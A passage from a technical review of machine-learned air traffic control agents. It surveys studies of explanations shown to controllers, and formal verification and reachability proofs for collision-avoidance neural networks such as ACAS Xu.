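| Statement | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the system proposed it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
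| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use it in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The heat map and storyboard were meant to help people understand why the computer had chosen its solution, but in hard conflicts they made no difference to understanding scores. Participants found the plain solution significantly more acceptable than either explanation, and trust did not differ significantly between the displays. All 11 experts preferred the plain solution, mainly because it was straightforward and let them decide faster.

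The experts may have preferred it partly because it resembled tools they already used, and some participants complained that the heat map covered information on the radar. Nearly all the published averages are exact ninths, which suggests they come from nine people rather than all 21. The study did not test explanations of a neural network, because the solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines sets of flight paths and mostly keeps the best. Hurter and colleagues report what participants thought of the displays, but not whether the solutions they drew were safer.

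MAHALO, the second project, tested whether controllers respond better to advice that matches their own style. An earlier experiment described by Westin and colleagues gave some reason to expect this. In it, 16 controllers received disguised replays of their own solutions as advice. They accepted this advice more often than advice that did not match, and responded to it faster.

For MAHALO, 34 Italian and Swedish controllers first solved 36 conflicts each. Several weeks later, they supervised an automated system that suggested headings in 18 short runs. The suggestions followed the controller's own style, the group's style, or a model optimised for separation and short routes. The display showed the new heading as a line, either alone, with a diagram of forbidden zones, or with both the diagram and text giving the system's target separation. Westin and colleagues measured acceptance, agreement,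 perceived similarity, understanding, workload, response time and how far the controller changed the planned separation. They had usable data from 32 participants.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on any of these measures, though responses tended to be less favourable. Matching the controller's style had significant effects, but they were inconsistent. In one Swedish scenario, controllers changed the planned separation by an average of 0.7 miles for personal advice and 2.0 miles for optimised advice. In an Italian scenario, they changed it by 1.6 miles for personal advice and 0.5 miles for optimised advice, so the optimised advice was closer to what they wanted.

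Weaknesses in the "personal" advice partly explain these results. There was too little data to train a reliable network for each controller, so the researchers based the personal models on patterns in six solutions to each conflict. Across those solutions, most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction or by how much. Westin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, a stronger claim than these results justify.

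The separation that controllers preferred was a better guide to how they responded to the optimised advice. Those who had tended to leave about the same distance as the advice generally responded to it more favourably.

Westin and colleagues compared these controllers with the rest on seven measures, for three displays and four combinations of country and scenario, making 84 comparisons. They found 11 significant differences, whereas chance alone would produce about four. When the text gave the planned separation, controllers who wanted a different one could see the mismatch and correct it, so lower acceptance may mean the explanation worked.

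In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues report on TAPAS, the only one of the three projects to test a reinforcement-learning conflict resolver in realistic control work. Spanish controllers used the resolver for three days with recorded traffic from two sectors near Madrid. A table listed each conflict and ranked the possible solutions, but did not explain how the network had chosen them. The researchers relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions, and do not say how many controllers took part.

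Most controllers said more explanation would not have improved their understanding, because they often had very little time before a conflict. They wanted reliable solutions and preferred to see one at a time. They tended to accept solutions they disagreed with, as long as they resolved the conflict. TAPAS also built a flow-management tool that used a decision tree to explain a network's delays. Its users thought the detail would be more useful in training and certification than in daily work.

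### Project Bluebird's displays

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports on controllers who watched two agents at work and commented aloud. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that constrained it. One agent, Falcon, also displayed its plans. The other, Hawk, had no plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer one from its past instructions and risked seeing a plan where none existed.

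The highlighting helped controllers diagnose errors. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but a controller pointed out that "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed, a 10-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5 miles. Falcon's plans were also useful, although one controller found them "a lot to interpret".

Controllers judged an agent by how well it controlled traffic, and understanding it did not make them trust it. They became more negative when it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues call the findings preliminary and do not report the number of participants. Neither agent was machine-learned; Hawk follows rules and Falcon optimises flight paths. Both identify the relevant aircraft as part of choosing an instruction, so the display can show them directly. For a neural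 network, engineers would have to estimate which aircraft were relevant and then test whether the estimate was faithful.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

None of these studies compared how often controllers caught faulty advice with and without an explanation. Overall acceptance rates are a poor substitute because they can improve even when controllers accept more faulty advice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 instructions are faulty, and an explanation raises acceptance of sound instructions from 80 to 90 per cent and of faulty ones from 20 to 30 per cent. Overall acceptance rises from 79.4 to 89.4 per cent, but controllers accept three faulty instructions instead of two.

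Guo's dissertation, *Safe and Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning for Aircraft Separation Assurance*, presents its decision-tree explanations as a way to improve users' trust. A regulator should also ask for evidence that users reject the agent's bad instructions, because more trust in a faulty agent would make it more dangerous.

To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in missed faults from 5 to 10 per cent, the experiment would need about 435 faulty instructions with explanations and 435 without. It would need more if each controller judged several, because one person's answers are not independent. Frequent faults would also keep controllers more alert than they would be in service. If one instruction in 10,000 were faulty in service and a controller approved 500 per shift, the controller would see a faulty one only about every 20 shifts.

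TAPAS included malfunctions while the system was acting automatically, and controllers noticed and took over in every run. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues expected it from well-trained controllers, and three days is too short for much complacency to develop. Participants in ARTIMATION warned that people who came to trust such a tool might stop checking its suggestions. Some, mostly students, said that seeing a different solution made them doubt their own.

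Controllers' current habit of checking their tools offers some protection. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed two British operations rooms and found that controllers learn where their tools are unreliable and check one against another. They are trained never to rely solely on tools. MAHALO's controllers were similarly reluctant to act on the system's advice without inspecting it, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*. Controllers could not maintain this habit if an agent issued instructions faster than anyone could check them.

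### What a controller can use in the seconds available

ARTIMATION's participants had at least 30 seconds to study each explanation after watching the traffic for 45 seconds, and some still said they lacked time. The Bluebird agent issued 81 instructions in half an hour, and reading explanations for all of them at 30 seconds each would take about 40 minutes. Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations in training, development and analysis after the event, rather than in time-pressured work.

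The TAPAS controllers' shortlist is more realistic: the aircraft in conflict, the time remaining, the smallest distance between them, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its route. Most of these items describe the traffic rather than the network, so separate forecasting software can check them and a controller can compare them with the radar. These checks would reveal an instruction that points an airliner at a third aircraft, even if nobody knew why the network had chosen it. The shortlist alone may not satisfy EASA's definition of explainability, so the applicant should agree on the display with EASA early.

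Controllers also need enough skill to act on what they see. In Britain they must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their authorisation for a sector. Procter and Rouncefield warn that a purely supervisory role could erode their skills. Before approving a supervised agent, the regulator would have to decide whether hours spent watching it count towards this minimum.

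## Proving properties of the neural network alone

An explanation covers one instruction, and a simulation covers the situations that someone chose to run. A proof can cover every situation in a stated region, including those between the test points. This is formal verification. Engineers choose a region $X$ of inputs and a condition $Y$ on the output, then try to establish

$$f(x)\in Y \quad \text{for every } x\in X$$

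where $f$ is the network. For example, $X$ might contain every situation with another aircraft close and directly ahead, and $Y$ might require the network to advise a turn. A program called a verifier searches $X$ for a counterexample, an input for which the output breaks the condition. If the verifier can show that there is none, the property holds. If it finds one, the engineers have a specific situation to examine.

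### The standard test case

Researchers usually test verifiers on ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second). Its designers stored a score for each advisory in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for current avionics.

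Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. The version that most researchers use has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It outputs a score for each of five advisories, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

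*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the ACAS Xu networks as the most widely used reference implementation in the literature. They suit this role because they are small, they perform a real task, and people broadly agree on what they should do in simple encounters. But ACAS Xu only turns one drone away from one intruder at short range, and doesn't control air traffic. A proof about its networks is evidence that verifiers can handle networks of that size, but not that a separation agent is safe.

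### A proof with two neurons

The hidden neurons in these networks, like the Bluebird agent's, pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero, a function called ReLU. Take a network with one input $x$, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(2x-1)+\text{ReLU}(1-2x)$$

Suppose the engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1. The quickest method is to follow the range of each quantity through the network. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, both $2x-1$ and $1-2x$ stay between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1. Adding the two maximums gives $y\le 2$, which is true but too weak to prove that $y\le 1$. The bound is loose because the first neuron reaches 1 only when $x=1$ and the second only when $x=0$, so the two maximums never occur together.

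Splitting the problem according to which neuron is active recovers that information:

| Case | Values of $x$ | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron active | ½ to 1 | $2x-1$ | 1 |
| Second neuron active | 0 to ½ | $1-2x$ | 1 |

The neurons switch over at $x=½$, where both output zero, so the two cases cover every input and $y\le 1$ is proved. Within each case, the network's output is a linear function of $x$, which standard methods for linear problems handle easily.

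The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each undecided neuron. Two neurons have four on-off combinations, although here two of them shrink to a single point. Three neurons could have eight, and $n$ neurons could have $2^n$. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

However, many neurons don't need to be split. If $x$ is between 0.6 and 1, the first neuron is always active and the second never is, so the ranges alone are enough to prove that $y\le 1$. A verifier can therefore handle a large network easily over a narrow region but fail on a small network over a wide one.

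### What Reluplex proved in 2017

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that avoids most of the splitting. The verifier searches for a counterexample while allowing neurons to break the ReLU rule temporarily, then repairs them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also narrows the range of each neuron's input during the search, so splitting on about 10 per cent of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

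They compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple properties of ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best of the others solved three. They then tried ten more realistic properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time for settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
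| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | None |
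| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

These results were a large advance, since earlier verifiers had handled networks with only 10 or 20 hidden neurons. But proving property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and engineers who retrain a network every week would struggle to repeat hundreds of such proofs.

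### What current verifiers can do

The same proofs now take seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which the organisers ran 13 verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. The contest included 186 tests that each paired an ACAS Xu network with a property and had a limit of 116 seconds. Three verifiers settled all 186, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

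One of the three, PyRAT, proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in under 3 seconds. It also found a counterexample to property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, in under 2 seconds. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, and developers have had years to tune their verifiers to these networks.

Better mathematics has helped too. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron's output with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When a neuron's input $z$ is between −1 and 1, its output is at most $(z+1)/2$. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron's output is then at most $x$ and the second's at most $1-x$, so their sum is at most 1. This proves the property without any splitting because the lines show how both outputs depend on $x$. When the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and checks many cases at once on a graphics processor.

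The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 123 of 200 properties for two image networks of about 70,000 parameters, which use a more complicated design.

The Bluebird separation agent has 128 hidden neurons and about 5,200 weights, so its network is smaller than any in ACAS Xu and probably small enough to verify. But it has ten inputs, while the ACAS Xu networks have five. Some verifiers divide the input region as well as splitting on neurons, and halving every input's range makes 32 boxes with five inputs but 1,024 with ten. An agent that observes a dozen aircraft would have many more inputs. For Li and colleagues' diffusion-based agent, a proof would also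 have to cover every value of the random noise and every step in which the network refines it.

### Whether to believe the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

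Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. On two image networks, α,β-CROWN settled 123 of 200 properties, while another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. The test excluded most cases with counterexamples, so it had little chance of exposing a false proof.

An applicant should therefore repeat important proofs with a second verifier built on different code. It would be better for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program could check it, which Ladner and colleagues describe as a long-term goal. A regulator could then more easily accept proofs from tools like Vibecheck without having to trust the tool's code. Vibecheck came second in the competition without a wrong answer, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

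Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in service rounds every result. If the scores of two instructions differ by a hundred-thousandth, the computer may choose the one that the proof ruled out. Engineers can allow for this by proving that the right instruction's score is better than any other by more than the largest possible rounding error.

### A network trained by reinforcement learning

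ACAS Xu networks learned from a table of correct answers, which a separation agent does not have. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a closer parallel, a Boeing collision avoidance network that Cofer checked with Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev. The network steers one aircraft around another and back to its route. It has eight inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and one output, a turn rate of up to 3 degrees a second in either direction. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft, and flew it in a controlled experiment with two real aeroplanes before the check.

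Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to test the network in six kinds of encounter where they knew what the aircraft should do. The network behaved as expected in only one. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found a case in which the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

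In a separate check, they looked for situations where the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart and the network's next turn brings them closer. If both fly at speed $v$, the distance $d$ changes at the rate

$$\dot d = v\,[\cos(\beta-\psi)-\cos(\beta-\omega)]$$

where $\beta$ is the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's nose, $\psi$ is the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's own, and $\omega$ is the turn made in the next second, with right turns positive. When the intruder is on the right, the distance shrinks if $\omega$ is greater than $\psi$. So if the intruder's heading converges by 2 degrees, the aircraft has to turn left by at least 2 degrees.

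The network failed this check for every intruder direction sampled. The check covers only aircraft whose headings differ by less than 3 degrees, because at larger differences no turn the network could make in one second would change whether the distance was growing or shrinking. At 60 metres a second, aircraft within that 3-degree limit would come at most about 6 metres closer in one second, so they would breach the minimum separation but would not be about to collide.

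The researchers also tested whether small changes in the inputs could reverse a turn. At one of five points, a change of 0.02 on the network's input scale, or about 3.6 degrees for an angle, was enough to switch the aircraft from a strong left turn to a right turn. They warn that the aircraft could swing from side to side.

The verifier's counterexamples may arise because the simulator seldom produced critical situations during training. Engineers can use the counterexamples to identify exactly which situations to add to the training. But retraining changes the weights, and a proof applies only to the weights that the verifier examined, so the engineers would have to repeat all the proofs.

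Marabou accepts only linear relationships, but one of the network's inputs depends on the sine of another input, an angle. The researchers therefore fixed that angle in each analysis, so each successful proof covers only one value of it.

### Who writes the properties

Marabou could find these faults because the researchers had written down what the aircraft should do. Cofer lists the completeness of requirements among the open problems for machine learning in aviation. A verifier cannot help with this because it checks only the properties it is given.

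Writing even one suitable property can be difficult. Katz and colleagues expected "clear of conflict" never to be the worst advisory when the intruder was distant and slow, but 35 networks broke this property. They later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Judging by the order of the published results, 39 of the 47 violations in the 2026 competition concern the same property. A regulator who used the number of violations to measure danger would therefore be badly misled.

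Suppose an applicant wants to prove that the Bluebird agent never chooses to do nothing when its two aircraft are on course to pass within 5 miles of each other. The passing distance depends on their speeds, which the network does not receive, and on their headings, which it receives only indirectly. The engineers would have to fix the speeds and approximate the dangerous situations with a set of boxes. The verifier would report false alarms if the boxes included harmless traffic, where doing nothing is correct, and the proof would not cover any dangerous situations outside the boxes.

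The properties also need to cover enough of the design domain. A property that restricts each of the ten inputs to half its range covers 1/1,024 of the possible input combinations. A hundred such properties, even with no overlap, would cover less than 10 per cent.

An applicant may need to show that two situations that differ by less than the radar error produce the same instruction, which means comparing two runs of the same network. The competition's older format for properties could not express such comparisons, but the version its organisers adopted in 2026 can. The new format can also describe two networks at once, so engineers could use it to check whether rounding the weights for the aircraft's or control centre's computer has changed any instructions.

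No one has yet written a formula for much of what makes a good controller. Instructors expect trainees to plan early, avoid needless instructions and leave the traffic in good order for the next controller. A controller watching Hawk dismissed a catch-up speed of 12 knots, but with a gap of 5.2 miles, the aircraft would lose separation in one minute at that speed. Engineers could write a rule for this pair of aircraft, but they would need others for climbing aircraft, thunderstorms and a busy radio frequency, and would then have to decide which rule takes priority.

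ACAS Xu avoids much of this difficulty because its table already contains an answer for every situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how researchers can divide the inputs into boxes and have a verifier compare the network with the table in each one. Cofer therefore counts ACAS Xu among the few uses where engineers may be able to show that a network has no unintended behaviour. He also argues that simple networks, with a few well-defined numerical inputs, could eventually qualify for the most critical aircraft functions. The Bluebird network might be simple enough by that standard, but nobody has a table of correct instructions to compare it with.

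### When every decision is right and the sequence is wrong

Suppose engineers prove that the agent always orders a turn when two airliners are head-on and less than 40 miles apart. At one radar update, the agent turns one of them 10 degrees left. Six seconds later it turns the same airliner 10 degrees right, and it keeps alternating. Every instruction satisfies the property, but the airliner only weaves along its original track. At a closing speed of 900 knots, the two aircraft lose separation after about 140 seconds.

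The engineers could add a property that forbids the agent from reversing a turn too soon. But the airliner has to turn back towards its route eventually, and whether that is safe depends on where both aircraft are by then. The network's weights do not contain that information. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion of the aircraft it controls.

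## Proving that aircraft stay apart as the encounter unfolds

The policy and the aircraft form a closed loop, because each instruction changes the aircraft's positions, which determine the next instruction. A simulation run follows one sequence of instructions and positions, while reachability analysis covers every sequence that can follow from a stated set of starting situations. It can therefore detect a policy that turns an airliner left and right until the airliner loses separation.

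### Following every path at once

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divide the possible encounters into small boxes called cells. One cell might contain every encounter in which the other aircraft is level and 120 to 150 feet above, while the aircraft with the network climbs at 10 to 12 feet a second. The analysis starts with all the cells in which an encounter could begin, and repeats these steps:

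1. For each cell, a verifier finds every instruction the network could give anywhere inside it.
2. For each of those instructions, the equations of motion give limits on where the aircraft could be one second later.
3. Every cell that overlaps those limits joins the next set of reachable cells.
4. If a reachable cell touches the forbidden region, the proof fails. Otherwise the new cells go back to step 1.

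The proof is finished when the set stops changing, because further steps would add nothing. It then holds however long the encounter lasts.

Most of this research checks only that aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The 5-mile separation minimum is about 60 times that horizontal distance, so a system could pass all these proofs and still lose separation in every encounter.

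The cells also cause false alarms. In the example, suppose the network can only advise a descent, which accelerates the aircraft downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. If $h$ is the height difference, $v$ the rate of climb and $a$ the vertical acceleration, the height difference one second later is

$$h' = h - v - \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

This comes to between 114 and 146 feet. The climb has stopped by then and the gap is about to widen, so the aircraft never get closer than 114 feet. But if the cells are 30 feet tall, this range overlaps the cell from 90 to 120 feet, and the analysis has to treat that whole cell as reachable. Part of it is below 100 feet, so the proof fails because of a near collision that cannot happen. With 15-foot cells, the lowest overlapping cell runs from 105 to 120 feet, so the analysis no longer raises this false alarm.

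Halving the cells in three dimensions makes eight times as many, which takes more computation, so Julian and Kochenderfer use small cells where the aircraft are close together and larger ones elsewhere. A successful proof holds for the real network as long as the aircraft move as the equations assume. If a proof fails, the cause may be either the network or cells that are too large.

### Proofs for two simplified systems

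Some ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified ones. VerticalCAS advises an aircraft to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises it to turn. The networks in both have three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. They proved both systems safe under these conditions:

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Other aircraft | Level flight | Straight flight at 110 knots, against 118 for the aircraft with the network |
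| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Queries to the verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for those queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Separation proved | 390 feet vertically when the aircraft meet | 1,046 feet horizontally |

These proofs assume that pilots accelerate or turn exactly as modeled. VerticalCAS remained safe when the acceleration varied by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed gap fell to 101 feet. The HorizontalCAS proof failed when turn rates varied even slightly. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the HorizontalCAS networks to give more alerts, the proof held with variations of 0.2 degrees a second.

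The proof that VerticalCAS keeps aircraft apart failed when it allowed for a three-second pilot delay. The network might advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb. Once the aircraft had climbed past the other one, the network would reverse its advice, and the pilot would be late again. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule outside the network that blocks repeated reversals. An applicant who relied on such a proof would have to keep the rule in the product.

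Uncertainty caused more serious problems for HorizontalCAS. Allowing position errors of 5 per cent of the range made the verifier take about 100 times as long, and the proof then failed because the network could alternate between strong left and strong right turns. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the analysis overestimated how close the other aircraft could get. This is a practical problem because airliners commonly follow one another at the same speed in en-route sectors.

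### Ten encounters with ACAS Xu

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves. They chose ten encounters between a drone and another aircraft at the same height, including a head-on approach, two tail chases and approaches from either side. These use five of the 45 networks. The other aircraft flies straight, both keep a constant speed, and the drone follows a new advisory every two seconds. The drone can start anywhere in an area of 10,000 by 400 feet.

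They used star sets, which are shapes with flat sides that can lean, so they fit the reachable positions more closely than boxes do. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, both proved all ten encounters safe. NNV took an average of 39 hours per encounter and nnenum took 172 seconds. (The paper's conclusion calls this a difference of about four orders of magnitude, but the averages differ by a factor of about 820.)

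The faster tool splits a set only when it needs to, and it replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with a linear approximation. A regulator should ask how large the error from that approximation could be. In one of the tail chases, the two tools were supposed to simulate the same drone, but their simulated positions for it differed by an average of 243 feet in one direction. The drone stayed well clear of a collision in both simulations.

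Long encounters are also difficult to analyse because the number of sets can multiply at each step. If the network could give either of two advisories at every step, the analysis would have to follow 512 sets by the tenth step, after about 20 seconds of flight. A separation agent that looks ten minutes ahead and acts on each radar update would need 100 steps. The tool would have to merge sets to keep their number down, and merging brings back the false alarms.

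Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, had less favourable results when they combined nnenum with the tool Verse. They found one ACAS Xu encounter safe, but in the second, about half the possible paths crossed the other aircraft's predicted path. Even the safe result is weaker than a strict proof, because Verse estimates some of its limits from simulations and those estimates are correct only with a stated probability.

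### Working backwards from a collision

Forward analysis can fail to prove that a policy is safe when an aircraft has two safe routes around another. If the aircraft can pass on the left or the right, a single convex shape that covers both routes also covers the space between them, where the other aircraft is. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) shows a forward analysis failing on a safe policy for this reason. Analysts can avoid the problem by working backward from a collision to find the situations that could lead to it.

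Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied this approach to the full range of speeds and directions. They started with every possible near mid-air collision and calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. They kept only the positions from which the network would have given the advisory that led to the later position, then repeated both steps, going back one second each time. If this led back to aircraft 10 nautical miles apart, where the system starts to act, Bak and Tran had found an unsafe encounter.

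To simplify the search, Bak and Tran rounded the network's inputs to a grid with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet a second and 1.5 degrees. They could then run the network at each grid point without analysing its neurons. The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute, and they confirmed the near collisions by replaying the encounters on the original network without rounding its inputs.

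In one of Bak and Tran's cases, a faster aircraft approaches a drone from behind. The drone is already moving clear, but the network turns it back into the aircraft's path. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flies straight, so sensor error, delayed response and a turn by the other aircraft cannot explain the result. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' ten proofs cover only a small part of the encounters the same networks have to handle, even if all ten are correct.

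Bak and Tran proved safety for a drone flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second (roughly 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes and covers only the network with rounded inputs. It checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at the top speed would close by 2,400 feet between checks, and the forbidden circle is only 1,000 feet across, so an aircraft could cross it between checks without being detected. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to cover the time between checks. When they lowered the drone's speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet a second, they found a near collision at 964.

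They also tested how well simulation would have found these faults. In encounters where the aircraft start at different heights and lose vertical separation, batches of 1.5 million random simulations found an average of 0.07 near collisions each, so more than nine in ten batches would find none. None of the 150 million simulations of this type produced a near collision with the drone flying faster than 343 feet a second.

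### Proving a safe envelope first

Analysts can also split the proof in two. They first prove that aircraft stay apart if every instruction obeys a rule called a safe envelope, and then prove that the network always obeys that rule. The second proof concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so a verifier can do it without following the aircraft through time.

If two airliners meet head-on at a closing speed of 900 knots, a 30-degree turn must be complete while they are still at least 19.3 miles apart. If the agent acts every six seconds, the gap shrinks by 1.5 miles between decisions. The rule could therefore let the agent leave both aircraft on course only if they are at least 20.8 miles apart, or 25.8 miles if pilots may take 20 seconds to respond. It would also have to forbid turning an aircraft back while its new path would pass within 5 miles of the other. This would stop the agent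 from weaving an airliner along its original track.

Jeannin and colleagues proved an envelope for the vertical advisories of ACAS X, and showed that the original design was unsafe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out the form of their theorem, which in simplified notation is

$$\text{safe start} \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl[(\text{give a safe advisory or keep the last one};\ \text{fly})^{*}\bigr]\ \text{no collision}$$

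The star means that the step in brackets can repeat any number of times, so the guarantee has no time limit. In this theorem, an advisory is safe if the aircraft could follow it indefinitely without further advice and never collide. Ensured separation applies the same idea but requires a much larger distance between aircraft.

Most verifiers accept only straight boundaries, but the boundary of the safe region is curved. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) replaced the curves with straight lines and found thousands of unsafe advisories. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) also begins with straight lines, but checks each apparent counterexample against the exact curve.

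Teuber and colleagues tested eight networks for vertical avoidance, each with 270 neurons and each used after a different previous advisory. With the other aircraft in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" stayed inside the envelope, and each proof took less than 25 minutes. The other six networks left it in many separate regions of the inputs, from 5,259 to 49,428 per network. In one case, a network reversed an instruction to climb, and the aircraft had a near collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, the two networks that had stayed inside the envelope also had counterexamples.

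Leaving the envelope does not always end in a collision, because a later advisory could correct the mistake. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS accounts for later advisories, which is one reason the failures do not contradict it. Another is that Teuber and colleagues tested different networks.

A network trained by reinforcement learning did much worse. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied it in a simple game where one aircraft climbs or descends to escape another that tries to hit it. They identified about 185,000 cells where the right choice guarantees escape and the wrong one does not. They could prove the network always chose correctly in only 21,400 of these cells, about 12 per cent. Over 90 per cent of the rest contained a real counterexample.

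Only 9.9 per cent of randomly sampled encounters ever reached one of the critical cells, so random simulations would seldom test them.

### From two aircraft to a sector

A sector with 20 aircraft has 190 pairs that could conflict. Checking them all would be manageable if analysts could treat each pair separately. Dong and colleagues did this for up to ten agents, each controlled by a network with two layers of 20 neurons, and needed 200 to 320 seconds per pair. At that rate, 190 pairs would take 11 to 17 hours on one computer, or less if several computers shared the work.

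Analysing all 20 aircraft together would be far harder. If four numbers describe each one (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), describing the whole sector takes 80. Dividing the range of each number into just ten intervals would give $10^{80}$ cells, even without altitude.

Treating pairs separately works only if the policy keeps each pair apart whatever the other aircraft are doing. An agent whose input covers the whole sector might turn aircraft A towards B to avoid C. The proof for A and B would therefore have to cover every instruction that any arrangement of the other 18 aircraft could cause. With so many inputs varying, verification would probably show that the network could give almost any instruction, so the proof would fail.

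Envelopes have a related problem when one aircraft must avoid two others. Aircraft A may have to turn at least 20 degrees right to avoid B, but no more than 10 degrees right to avoid C. No turn by A avoids both, even though each pair has a solution on its own, so the agent has to move B or C instead, which could cause a conflict with one of their neighbours. Even a simple turn can have distant effects, since an airliner that flies 30 degrees off course for five minutes at 450 knots ends up nearly 19 nautical miles to one side of its route. The proof therefore has to show that at least one safe instruction will always be available and that the agent will choose a safe one.

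Uncertainty reduces the number of instructions that can be proved safe. For example, two airliners may be flying at 450 knots on paths that cross at right angles, with the first ten minutes from the crossing point. If their speeds could differ from the forecast by up to 20 knots, the forecast must show them passing 10.2 miles apart to guarantee 5 miles. A proof that covers these errors would have to reject many instructions that controllers could safely give, because controllers can correct the forecast as the aircraft get closer. Including these corrections would make the proof less restrictive but would require analysing the closed loop again.

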